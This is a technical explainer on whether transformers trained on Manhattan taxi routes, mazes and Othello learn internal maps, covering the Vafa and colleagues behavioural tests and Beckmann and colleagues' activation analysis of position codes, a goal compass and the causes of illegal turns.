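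The cheese-seeking agent that Turner describes is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) found eleven channels, or internal maps, that track the location of the cheese. Editing these channels partly controlled where the agent went. These edits are similar to switching connections in Stan and Terry, except that they change the goal rather than the layout. They show that the agent uses a stored goal location, but not how it finds a route there.

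### The missing steps

No published study appears to trace how a maze transformer turns its stored connections into a complete route. The account of Stan and Terry does not identify which later heads read the connection features or explain how those heads combine the connections with the target to choose a direction.

Causal scrubbing could test whether the network finds the route by working back from the target. Researchers could take two mazes with the same origin, target and final three steps but different layouts elsewhere, and exchange the activations that they believe store those three steps. If the network works this way, it should still solve both mazes, and exchanging activations between mazes with different final steps should cause errors that match the inserted steps.

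## Judging a street map from the model's routes

Researchers can also test for a map without looking inside the network. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues compared the sequences of turns their transformers allowed with the real streets of Manhattan. These tests don't require a theory of where a network stores its map or how it chooses a route.

### Three sets of rides

The taxi records came from early 2014, and the researchers matched each pickup and dropoff to the nearest intersection. They trained a separate network on each kind of route.

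| Training set | How the researchers made the routes | Sequences | Parameters in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | The shortest route between pickup and dropoff | 2.9 million | 89.3 million |
| Noisy shortest paths | The shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, which imitate traffic | 31 million | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | Random streets from a random starting point | 91 million | 1.5 billion |

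The training and test data shared no origin-destination pairs. On new pairs, between 96% and 99% of each network's routes used only real streets. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

The random-walk data contain about 39 times as many tokens as the shortest-path data, so any advantage of training on random walks could come from the amount of data as well as the kind of route.

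### Why legal turns are weak evidence

The usual behavioural test checks whether the network's top prediction is legal at each point of a ride. All three networks score 100% after rounding, but each makes some illegal predictions.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network which allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible history also allows exactly the legal routes, so in theory it is enough to check next moves. But a network can be nearly perfect on next moves and still contain almost no information about the world. Their example is a version of Connect 4 on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Every column stays open until it is full, so a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board.

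Guessing works less well in Manhattan. The average intersection has 9,846 / 4,580 ≈ 2.15 outgoing streets, so a random choice among the eight compass directions would be legal about 27% of the time. Repeating the previous direction would probably do better, because many streets continue past the next corner. The networks score far above 27%, so they have learned a lot about which turns are possible where. But the test covers only the next move, and it can't distinguish between two intersections with the same exits.

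### Same place, same continuations

Vafa and colleagues based two stricter tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages. It implies that two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. If the states differ, it may take many moves to reach one that is legal after one history and illegal after the other. In the taxi task, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination, because the ride may end only at the destination. Manhattan therefore has about 21 million states.

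A single two-way street with four intersections is enough to show how the tests work. Suppose that every ride starts at 1, the destination is 4, and east is to the right:

```
1 ── 2 ── 3 ── 4
```

The only legal move at 1 is east. At 2 and 3, the taxi can go east or west. At 4, it can go west or end the ride.

The *compression* test uses two histories that lead to the same state. "East, east, west" and "east, west, east" both lead to 2, so the network should allow the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues count a move as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%. Suppose the network allows "east, east, end" after the first history, but gives the "end" in that continuation a probability of only 0.2% after the second. The pair then fails, because the network has treated one place as two. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one history and checked them after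 the other. A pair failed if any move was disallowed.

The *distinction* test uses histories that lead to different states. Intersections 2 and 3 have the same legal next moves, but "east, east" is legal only from 2. If continuations can have up to five moves, there are three shortest ones that are legal from 2 but not from 3. The first three rows of this table list them, and the table also shows what an imaginary network might allow.

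| Continuation | Legal from 2 | Legal from 3 | Allowed after a history leading to 2 | Allowed after a history leading to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, east | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| East, west, east, east | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| West, east, east, east | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| West, west | No | Yes | Yes | No |

*Recall* is the share of true differences that the network reproduces. It is 2/3 here because the network doesn't separate the two places in the second row. *Precision* is the share of the network's differences that are real. The network allows three continuations only after the history leading to 2, but one of them, "west, west", is illegal there, so precision is also 2/3.

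Neither test is enough alone. A network that allows east and west after every history passes the compression test perfectly but has zero recall on the distinction test. A network that treats every history as a separate place could do well on the distinction test and still fail the compression test.

### The scores for Manhattan

The following table compares the new scores with the legal-turn test and with a linear probe for the current intersection.

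| Network | Legal top prediction | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network separates different states almost perfectly, but it treats two routes to the same state alike only half the time. This second measure, called compression, rises to 100% when only the next move is compared, so the disagreements appear in later moves.

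A compression score of 0.50 could come from widespread errors in the network's map or from rare mistakes on long routes. Suppose each continuation has 50 moves. Thirty continuations then require 1,500 checks, and a network that failed each check independently once in 2,000 times would pass only 47% of pairs.

The result also depends on the 1% threshold. In a smaller set of tests, the random-walk network's compression score was 0.46 at that threshold and 0.79 at a threshold of 0.01%, where distinction precision was 1.00 and recall 0.97. At 0.0001%, compression reached 0.99, but recall fell to 0.11 because almost any move counted as allowed. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes any of the networks coherent. That is clearly true of the two shortest-path networks, but the random-walk network comes fairly close at 0.01%.

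The low recall of the shortest-path networks has another possible cause. For full recall, a network must allow every legal move, including moves away from the destination. Such moves almost never occur in the shortest paths these networks were trained on, so a network may give them a very low probability even if it has learned that the street exists.

Transformers can pass these tests. Vafa and colleagues also applied them to Othello networks. The network trained on random legal games, whose stored board other researchers had edited successfully, scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall. A network trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. In both Othello and Manhattan, the training data with the most varied moves gave the best results.

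The architecture may be one reason for poor compression. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that attention lets a transformer look up earlier tokens at any step, so nothing forces it to condense the history into one state. They add a training objective that rewards the transformer when a small second network can predict its next activations from its current ones.

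Another approach is to train the network to predict several future tokens at once, which makes its representations of histories that share a future more similar. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, show that this can also strengthen transitions that are not in the data. They trained a tiny linear model on two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. When it had to predict two steps ahead, it also strengthened the transition from A to D. A network could therefore compress histories better but add false streets to its map. They propose extra training terms to prevent this, and report more legal routes and better handling of disturbances in experiments that included the taxi data.

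### Drawing the map from the routes

To show what the low scores might mean, Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each network's routes implied. They had each network write routes for 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and followed each route turn by turn, adding the real street where one existed. When a turn was illegal, it added a false street to a nearby intersection, choosing the one from which it could follow the rest of the route furthest. It limited the length of the false streets and the number leaving each intersection.

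The resulting maps don't look much like Manhattan. Some streets labelled northwest leave an intersection in that direction but end east of it, and others would have to be flyovers above existing streets. Even with these additions, the algorithm could not fit 1,323 to 1,987 of the random-walk network's 6,400 routes, depending on the limits.

The random pairs were harder than the training rides, and the share of legal routes fell from above 95% to between 65% and 80%. However, the maps still contained impossible streets when the researchers used 50,000 routes between pairs drawn from the training distribution.

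The researchers also tested whether routes based on a correct map, but with occasional mistakes, would produce an equally bad map. They took legal routes and changed the direction of one turn in some of them, matching the share of routes the network had got wrong (20% for random walks). The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

This control rules out isolated random slips, but not mistakes about where the taxi is. Suppose a network has a perfect map of the four-intersection street but places the taxi at intersection 2 when it is at 3. It writes "east, east, end", which is correct from 2. From 3, the first move leads to 4 and the second leads off the map, so the algorithm would draw a street going east from 4 that is not in the network's map. A wrong position can also cause several related errors in a row, which changing a single turn does not reproduce.

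### Forcing the taxi off its route

The *detour test* checks whether a network can still reach its destination when some of its turns are changed. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's turn with another legal one. Random detours used any legal turn, and adversarial detours used the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. The destination always remained reachable. The table gives the percentage of rides that were still valid.

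| Network and type of detour | 0% replaced | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths, random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks, random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Shortest paths, adversarial | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths, adversarial | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks, adversarial | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

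The shortest-path network handled detours very badly. Its rides average about 38 turns, and with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of rides of that length would have no detour. The network completed 69%, so it seems to have recovered from hardly any detours, whereas a driver with a usable map could find another way after a wrong turn.

The random-walk network, by contrast, completed 97% of rides even when the researchers replaced half of its turns with random ones. It struggled only when they replaced three quarters. Detours were less unfamiliar to this network because its training had included many wandering routes, but remembering routes could hardly explain how well it did.

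Vafa and colleagues concluded from the scores, maps and detours together that their transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". The evidence is strong for the two networks trained on shortest paths, but for the random-walk network it depends much more on how one interprets the compression score and the false streets.

### What a network learns from a few new examples

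A network could do one task well and still organise its knowledge in a way that is useless for other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested how networks generalise when they learn something new. They call the test an *inductive bias probe*, although it uses the networks' outputs rather than their activations.

On the four-intersection street, a researcher would give each intersection a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on a few histories, each paired with the label of the intersection it leads to. The network would then label new histories. The researcher would repeat this many times with new random labels. If the network organises histories by intersection, two histories that lead to intersection 2 should get the same label, while a history that leads to intersection 2 and one that leads to intersection 3 should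 get different labels in about half the rounds.

The 2025 study used Othello and a line of five positions, on which an agent moves left, moves right or stays. The line was its closest equivalent to the taxi data, which it did not use. For each network, the researchers made 100 small datasets of 100 examples, trained a separate copy on each, and compared the copies' answers on other sequences. A score of 0 means the network did no better than an uninformative one, and 1 is perfect. The table includes a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes one token at a time and carries a summary forward.

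| Task and network | Same state, same answer: untrained | Same state, same answer: trained | Different states, different answers: untrained | Different states, different answers: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Line, LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Othello, transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Othello, LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

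The "trained" networks had first learned to predict moves. Their top predictions were legal every time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello. Yet the transformer tended only weakly to generalise by position on the line, and learning Othello made it worse at distinguishing different boards.

Vafa and colleagues then asked whether the networks were grouping states by their legal next moves instead. On the line, the three inner positions all allow the same moves, as intersections 2 and 3 do on the four-intersection street. The transformer's score for separating different states was 0.63 when the states had the same legal moves and 0.71 when they did not. In Othello, the two scores were 0.46 and 0.63. All five types of network in the study showed the same pattern. This tendency only partly explains how the transformer groups states, because it still separated many that had the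 same legal moves.

In the study's best-known example, a transformer learned to predict the orbits of planets almost perfectly, but after further training on gravitational forces, its answers did not follow Newton's law. The researchers fitted a formula to its answers for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them correct. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the law each time.

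The Othello results are less clear. An untrained network has no model of the board, yet it also scored high, so something else can raise the scores. The scores also changed with the amount of new data. From 10 examples to 500, the trained transformer's score for the same state fell from 0.86 to 0.58, while its score for different states rose from 0.36 to 0.85. Previous training on Othello did help with other questions about the board. For example, the transformer identified which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy after that training and 75.4% without it. So the network had learned something useful about the board, even if it didn't generalise by whole boards from a few examples.

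### The case for testing behaviour

People who use a navigation system depend on its routes, not its activations. A linear probe could find the taxi's position from the shortest-path network's activations 91% of the time, but a single detour usually made its route fail. Someone who saw only the probe result would have badly overestimated the network.

Unlike probes, behavioural tests also make no assumption about how a network represents the world. The first linear probes on the Othello network failed because of such an assumption. Vafa and colleagues note that their test avoids this problem because it checks only whether two histories lead to the same state. Researchers also don't have to decide which of many decodable facts the network uses.

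Researchers can use such tests on systems whose activations they can't access. Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it judged further clues consistently in only 21% of cases.

### The case against

A good score is not enough to tell how a network produced it. Li and colleagues made this point with their lookup table for tic-tac-toe, and a table of every history on a short street would similarly pass the compression and distinction tests. The objection is weaker in practice for Manhattan, because a network of realistic size cannot store every route separately. With two choices at each corner, there are about a billion possible 30-turn routes from a single intersection.

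The tests also need an exact description of the world to compare with the network's output. The compression and distinction tests work only for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) requires only a list of the valid next moves after each sequence, which allows more complicated worlds.

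A bad score is no easier to interpret, because a faulty map and a mistake about the current position can produce the same illegal turns. Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk network's activations and attributed most of its illegal turns to errors about position.

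## Finding the map inside the Manhattan model

In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues published a preprint with the most complete test so far of whether a navigation network has a map and uses it. The network that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks produced routes that implied a map of Manhattan full of impossible streets, and the preprint tried to find out where these mistakes came from. Nobody appears to have published a reply or repeated the analysis. Checking it should be feasible, because the code is public and most of the results concern networks that other researchers had already released.

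### Reading the taxi's position

The researchers first needed a direction in activation space for each intersection. They averaged the activations over many visits to an intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections:

u_v = c_v − c̄

Here c_v is the average for intersection v, c̄ is the overall average, and u_v is the feature for v. They obtained features for 4,516 of the 4,580 intersections. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the average c_v closest to the current activations. At layer 18 this gave the right intersection 99.7% of the time, compared with 98.1% for a trained linear probe. In a larger set of rides, the method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections, and 77.8% of the time at the worst intersection.

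This result added little to the debate by itself, because Vafa and colleagues had already read the position with 99% accuracy and still judged the map incoherent. A network could give every intersection its own code without storing anything about how the intersections relate to each other.

The features contain some geography. The researchers fitted a linear readout on 80% of the intersections and used it to predict the latitude and longitude of the rest. At layer 6, its R² was 0.988 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). In an untrained network of the same design, R² was 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. These baselines are probably high partly because rides through neighbouring intersections tend to share origins and destinations, and even random weights mix those tokens into the activations. The trained network clearly has more geographical information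 than the untrained one, but the researchers did not show that it uses these coordinates.

### Teleporting the taxi

To test whether the network uses its stored position, the researchers changed that position and checked the next turn. Suppose the destination D has one neighbour to the west, X, and another to the south, T:

```
X ──► D
      ▲
      │
      T
```

The prompt contains an origin, the destination D and one move, which takes the taxi to X. The correct next move is east. At the token for the latest move, the researchers subtract the feature for X and add the feature for T:

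h ← h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

They do this only once, at layer 11. If the network uses the stored position, its top choice should now be north, although the prompt still places the taxi at X.

This edit produced the 93.0% success rate on the 200 test scenes mentioned earlier. The researchers had also used those scenes to choose the edit's strength, so results on a larger set of 24,877 scenes are a better guide. On that set, the edit raised the average probability of the right move from 10.0% to 56.9%.

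The paper's headline figure is that the edit worked in at least one scene for 99.3% of the 4,202 testable intersections. This standard is lenient because each intersection had about six scenes on average, and an edit that succeeded 8% of the time would work at least once in six independent attempts for about 39% of intersections. The edit also worked in more than half of the scenes for 94.0% of intersections and in every scene for 65.8%, which is more impressive.

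The test shows that the stored position affects which turn the network chooses. But it covers only the next move, after a very short prompt and right beside the destination, so it doesn't show whether the network could complete a long ride from the new position.

### Where the streets lead

A map also has to contain the streets, so the researchers first looked for the legal moves at each intersection. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the network's own final step to the activations of an intermediate layer, converting them directly into token scores. At layer 31, it gave exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4% of the intersections, compared with 9.6% for always guessing the most common set.

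A network can store which moves are legal without having a map. In the earlier example of a street with four intersections, it could store that east is legal at intersection 2 without storing that east leads to intersection 3. The *steering test* checks whether the network also stores where moves lead. The researchers gave the network a four-token prompt and replaced the activations at the first three tokens with averages, so that they did not represent any particular ride. They added the feature for one intersection at the third token and supplied a move as the fourth. As they strengthened the added feature, they measured which of the 4,516 features grew most at the fourth token.

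The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested and in the top five for 93.3%. Every starting intersection in the test had at least two exits, so a network that activated neighbouring intersections regardless of the move would rank the right one first at most about half the time.

In the *probing test*, the researchers trained eight linear probes, one for each compass direction, on activations from ordinary rides. Each probe predicts the feature of the intersection its move would lead to, whether or not the taxi makes that move. The probes identified the right intersection for 89.2% of legal moves from intersections left out of the probes' training data. With shuffled targets, accuracy was 0.03%.

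The probes could not have memorised where the streets from these intersections lead, but they may have learned general rules, such as how a move east usually changes the position code. Their success shows that the code is regular enough for such rules to work. The steering test provides a different kind of evidence because the network itself, rather than a probe, has to produce the next intersection.

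The two tests do not always agree. In two smaller networks trained on random walks, the probes found the next intersection for 81.9% and 94.8% of moves, but in the steering test the right answer was in the top five for only 39.7% and 17.5% of streets. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the steering test is too artificial for these networks because it supplies only one earlier position. They therefore treat success in the steering test as good evidence of a street map, but do not treat failure as evidence against one. This is reasonable, but they decided it after seeing the results, and it means that the evidence for a street map in the smaller networks comes mostly from the probes.

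### Keeping track of position

The random-walk network stores the taxi's position at each move and uses recent positions to work out the next one. Beckmann and colleagues call this a *look-back window*. A transformer could instead start from the origin and combine all the turns so far at every step, but that would take more work.

They tested this on rides of 27 to 34 moves by removing the position information from earlier tokens and then reading the current intersection.

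| Earlier positions that the network can use | Current intersection read correctly |
|---|---|
| All | 99.8% |
| The last 20 | 99.2% |
| The last 6 | 91.7% |
| The last one | 60.0% |
| None | 14.8% |

Removing an equally large random part of the activations left accuracy at 99.8%, and removing the directions for the moves left it at 99.0%. So on long rides, unlike the small grid-walking transformers, the network is not averaging compass directions. On rides of two to four moves, the position could still be read correctly 69.2% of the time with no earlier positions, presumably because a position is easy to work out from the origin when there are only a few turns.

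If the network misplaces the taxi at one move, using several earlier positions instead of only the last one can help it correct the mistake.

### A compass for the destination

The taxi's position and the street layout determine which turns are legal, but the network also has to choose among them. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network stores the direction from the taxi to the destination, which they call a *goal compass*.

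They sorted rides into 16 groups by this direction and averaged the activations in each group, after correcting for the intersection. From the group averages μ_b and the angles θ_b, they built two axes:

v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b

v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b

The dot products of the current activations with these axes, each scaled to length 1, give two coordinates whose angle is the estimated direction to the destination. For example, if angles run clockwise from north and the products are 4 for the cosine axis and 3 for the sine axis, the estimated direction is about 37° east of north. At layer 16, the median error of this readout on new rides was 18.1°.

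The researchers then set the compass to a direction of their choice and let the taxi make up to 12 legal moves. The median error between that direction and the direction from the taxi's start to its endpoint also happened to be 18.1°. The street grid accounts for little of this error, since the best possible 12-move routes had a median error of only 1.0°.

Removing the compass had a very specific effect:

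| Moves from origin to destination | Arrivals, no edit | Arrivals, compass removed | Arrivals, random plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| 7–11 | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| 12–17 | 99% | 38% | 98% |
| 18–32 | 94% | 23% | 94% |

Between 99.5% and 99.7% of moves were still legal without the compass. The taxi kept to the streets but no longer headed for its destination, so it arrived mainly when the destination was close enough to find by wandering. A test that counted only legal moves would not have detected the compass.

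Two more features control when a ride ends and how directly the taxi travels. The first is active when the taxi is at its destination, and adding it elsewhere makes "end" the network's top choice in 98.3% of cases. The training rides are random walks, so the network's routes wander too, and those that end at the destination are on average 3.72 times as long as the shortest path. Adjusting the second feature to make routes more direct reduced this ratio to 1.26, but the share of rides that ended at the destination also fell, from 94.7% to 88.6%. The network's routes therefore wander because of the rides it learned from, not because it lacks geographical information.

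### Thousands of intersections in a small space

If the map is this good, something else must cause the illegal turns. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of them to how the network stores intersections. The 4,516 features lie mostly in the 244 dimensions mentioned earlier, so they overlap heavily. On average, a feature is 48.1° from its nearest neighbour. At that angle, an activation that points exactly along one feature also registers on the other at 67% of its strength.

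This makes the network sensitive to noise. Suppose the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 509, the level to which the researchers restored weak signals in one of their repairs. The nearest neighbour then registers at about 340, so noise would have to add 169 more to the neighbour than to the true intersection to make it the strongest. If the signal is 171, the gap is only 57. In the mildest errors the researchers found, typical noise along a single direction was 56, and it could strengthen any of thousands of wrong intersections.

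Many of these mistakes do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features. The researchers sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves. For 91.4% of intersections, the feature was closer to the average of its own group than to that of any other group. This figure is a little too high because each feature contributes to its own group's average. The researchers call this arrangement *affordance packing*; an "affordance" is an action that a situation permits.

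On the four-intersection street, the taxi can go east or west at both 2 and 3. A network that mistakes 2 for 3 will still choose a legal move, and it may recover its position before the error matters. Mistaking 3 for 4 is worse, because the network might end the ride too early. If the network has to confuse similar codes sometimes, it is best if those codes represent intersections with the same exits.

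Vafa and colleagues treated grouping states by their legal next moves as a sign that a sequence model had failed to learn the full state. The random-walk network groups states this way, but it also has a code that identifies nearly every intersection. The grouping may even help the network choose legal moves when that code is unclear.

### How a turn becomes illegal

Beckmann and colleagues generated 20,000 new rides between distant origins and destinations, similar to the rides Vafa and colleagues had used to draw the network's map. They call this the *stress test*. Of the new rides, 8.5% included an illegal turn.

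These rides differ from the training data in that the destination is typically 32 moves from the origin, compared with 9 in ordinary rides. Because the network wanders, it is often still far from the destination after many moves. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination make up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the stress test, but they account for 57.4% of the illegal turns. In these unfamiliar states, the signal for the taxi's position is much weaker.

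The position signal also depends on the destination, and nobody has explained why. When the researchers replaced a nearby destination with a distant one, leaving the origin and all the moves unchanged, the signal weakened in 86.5% of cases.

They sorted the 1,681 illegal turns by the state of the activations just before each one. The last column of the table gives the proportion by which the probability of an illegal turn fell when they removed the noise from the position code and kept the signal for the true intersection.

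| Type of failure | Share | State of the position code | Removed by clearing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | 28.7% | An unrelated intersection is strongest | 63% |
| Fatal slip | 24.7% | A wrong but fairly similar intersection is strongest | 80% |
| Silent slip | 23.9% | The true intersection is strongest, but others are active too | 90% |
| Give-up slip | 16.2% | Very noisy, combined with a signal to stop | 74% |
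| Unlucky draw | 6.0% | Illegal turns had a total probability below 0.1% | Not applicable |
| Unclassified | 0.5% | None of the above | Not applicable |

The signal for the true intersection is stronger in a typical harmless error (360) than in a fatal slip (244) or full corruption (171). The wrong intersection that takes over also has the same legal moves as the true one, whereas in a fatal slip it typically shares only a third of them.

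The definition of a silent slip is weak because it only requires the illegal turn to be legal at one of up to twelve other strongly active intersections. A random intersection would permit the turn 32% of the time, so at least one of twelve random intersections would permit it about 99% of the time. Two other results are stronger evidence. Clearing the noise removes 90% of the probability of illegal turns, and the most active wrong intersection permits the turn 55% of the time, compared with 32% for a random one.

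The researchers also produced such errors on purpose. In 400 states where the position was clear, they added the feature for a wrong intersection, choosing a feature that was already slightly active. At the highest strength, the network's top choice became illegal in 48% of cases, and each of these illegal moves would have been legal at the added intersection. Adding a random direction caused illegal moves in 12% of cases. This satisfies the condition that a network must be able to misrepresent the world, since storing a wrong position leads it to make a wrong turn that fits that position.

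### Why the detour and compression scores were low

Vafa and colleagues had two other reasons to doubt the map, and Beckmann and colleagues repeated both tests. In the hardest detour test, with 75% adversarial detours, 63.1% of the rides succeeded, compared with 51% (standard error 5 points) originally. Single detours disturbed the stored position no more than the network's own moves did. But adversarial detours usually lead away from the destination, so repeated ones put the taxi in the same unfamiliar situation of being far from its destination after many moves. Full corruption accounted for 49.0% of the illegal turns here.

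Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the compression test. In every pair, they read the same, correct intersection from the network at the end of both routes. The failures arose later, in the continuations, even though failing this test seems to imply that the network treats one place as two.

To confirm this, they took pairs of 12-move routes to 60 intersections and changed only the destination.

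| Moves to the destination | Illegal moves per thousand | Compression score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 5–11 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| 12–20 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 21–30 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 31–45 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

The same network, tested at the same intersections after the same routes, scores almost perfectly when the destination is close and very badly when it is far away. With distant destinations, the 30 continuations typically have more than 80 moves each, so even rare errors make most pairs fail. For the random-walk network, this effect of distance is strong evidence that the low compression score does not come from treating one intersection as several.

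### Correcting the position during a ride

If weak position signals cause the failures, strengthening those signals should reduce the failures. In a final test, the researchers added the feature for the true intersection at layer 11 after every move.

| Measure | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Stress-test rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
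| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The correction eliminated about two thirds of the rides with illegal turns, but only a quarter of the failures in the detour test and a third of those in the compression test. The network also could not make this correction alone, because the researchers used the real street map to work out where the taxi was.

Supplying the true position might help even a network whose map was wrong. If it had stored the wrong end for some street, it would misjudge its position after driving down that street, and the correction would fix this before the next turn. The improvement alone therefore cannot show whether the network has a faulty map or tracks its position poorly. The pattern of errors is better evidence. False or missing streets should cause errors on short and long rides alike, but illegal moves were about 150 times as common with the most distant destinations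 as with the nearest ones.

A poor sense of position does not explain every failure either. In the stress test, the network failed to reach its destination on 19% of rides, but only 8.5% of rides contained an illegal turn, so more than half of the failures happened without one. In those cases, the taxi stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves while still on real streets. A better position signal might not prevent these failures.

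### Networks that learned from other routes

The evidence for an accurate map applies to networks trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on four other networks. Two came from Vafa and colleagues, who had trained one on shortest paths and the other on noisy shortest paths. The other two were smaller random-walk networks from Teoh and colleagues, one of which had an additional training objective.

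| Network | Intersections read reliably | Teleportation works in most scenes | Next intersection read by probes | Stress rides with no illegal turn | Detour rides completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
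| Random walks, small, next-latent prediction | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The original verdict holds up much better for the two networks trained on shortest paths. They have no reliable position code of the kind found in the other networks, and they fail almost every ride with detours. They do have a goal compass, which steers the taxi with median errors of 25.8° and 23.2° and is useful on a direct route even without an accurate position.

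The 12.7% figure, however, counts only intersections that the difference-of-means method identifies at least 90% of the time, and this method works poorly on the shortest-path network. In a separate comparison, it found the right intersection in 53.9% of cases, while a trained probe found it in 92.3%, close to the 91% that Vafa and colleagues had reported. The network therefore represents its position, but not as a simple direction for each intersection. The probe's directions still worked less well for teleportation, succeeding in 20.5% of scenes compared with 35.5% for differences of means. From the probe's accuracy alone, this network's position code would have seemed nearly as good as the others'.

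The low street scores for these networks are also ambiguous. The researchers trained the same kind of probe to predict the *current* intersection, and its accuracy at places left out of training was only 50.3% for shortest paths and 33.2% for noisy shortest paths. A probe that often fails to identify where the taxi is is unlikely to predict where a street leads, so the networks might store more of the streets than the probes detect.

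Among the random-walk networks, the small ones navigate better than the large one, although their maps are no better on most measures. They lose track of the taxi less often. A wrong intersection was the strongest in 1.52% of steps in the large network, 0.56% in the small one with ordinary training, and 0.24% in the small one with next-latent prediction. Size is probably not the reason, because the small networks were also trained for longer. Teoh and colleagues trained them on the data six times, for a total of about 28.4 billion tokens, while the large network was trained on it once, for about 4.7 billion.

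### Training a network to predict its next state

*Next-latent prediction*, the extra objective that Teoh and colleagues introduced, is meant to make a transformer keep a complete summary of the ride in its current activations. The small second network mentioned earlier receives the transformer's final activation vector at one token, together with the next token, and has to predict the transformer's vector there. The total penalty is

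L = L_token + λ₁L_state + λ₂L_output

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong tokens. L_state measures how far the predicted vector is from the real one, and L_output compares the token probabilities the two vectors produce. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two added terms. After training, the transformer can run without the second network.

The second network has no access to the earlier part of the ride, so it can succeed only if the current vector already contains what it needs, which for a taxi means the intersection and the destination. It must also determine where each move leads, so the objective encourages the transformer to store streets in a regular way. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the vector contains everything from the past that is relevant to predicting the future.

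In their own tests, the compression score rose from 0.65 to 0.71 with next-latent prediction, and the share of valid rides with 75% random detours rose from 85% to 95%. Training a network to predict several tokens ahead also gave 95% valid rides, but a compression score of only 0.64. Zhong and colleagues found that training to predict several tokens ahead improved compression on the same taxi data, so the method's effect may depend on how researchers apply it.

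Beckmann and colleagues measured smaller benefits for driving. Using the original benchmark code and adversarial detours, they found that next-latent prediction raised compression from 0.523 to 0.556 and the share of detour rides completed from 77.5% to 78.5%. The clearest difference was in the streets, where the objective should help most and where probe accuracy rose from 81.9% to 94.8%. But they compared only one network of each kind, so another training run could give a different gap.

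### Which abilities develop first

To see how the map forms, Beckmann and colleagues trained another small network on random walks and tested it at intervals over 300,000 updates. The first row of measurements below uses the logit lens on the average activations for each intersection.

| Measure | 700 updates | 1,500 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | 38.6% | 86.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
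| Error of the goal compass | 32.9° | 24.6° | 19.4° | 19.1° | 18.3° |
| Intersections read reliably | 3.8% | 8.8% | 71.1% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection read by probes | 12.3% | 20.5% | 59.4% | 74.9% | 82.6% |
| Stress rides with no illegal turn | 2.9% | 3.3% | 48.5% | 87.0% | 95.0% |
| Features closest to their own legal-move group | 62.6% | 87.1% | 98.3% | 95.2% | 89.0% |

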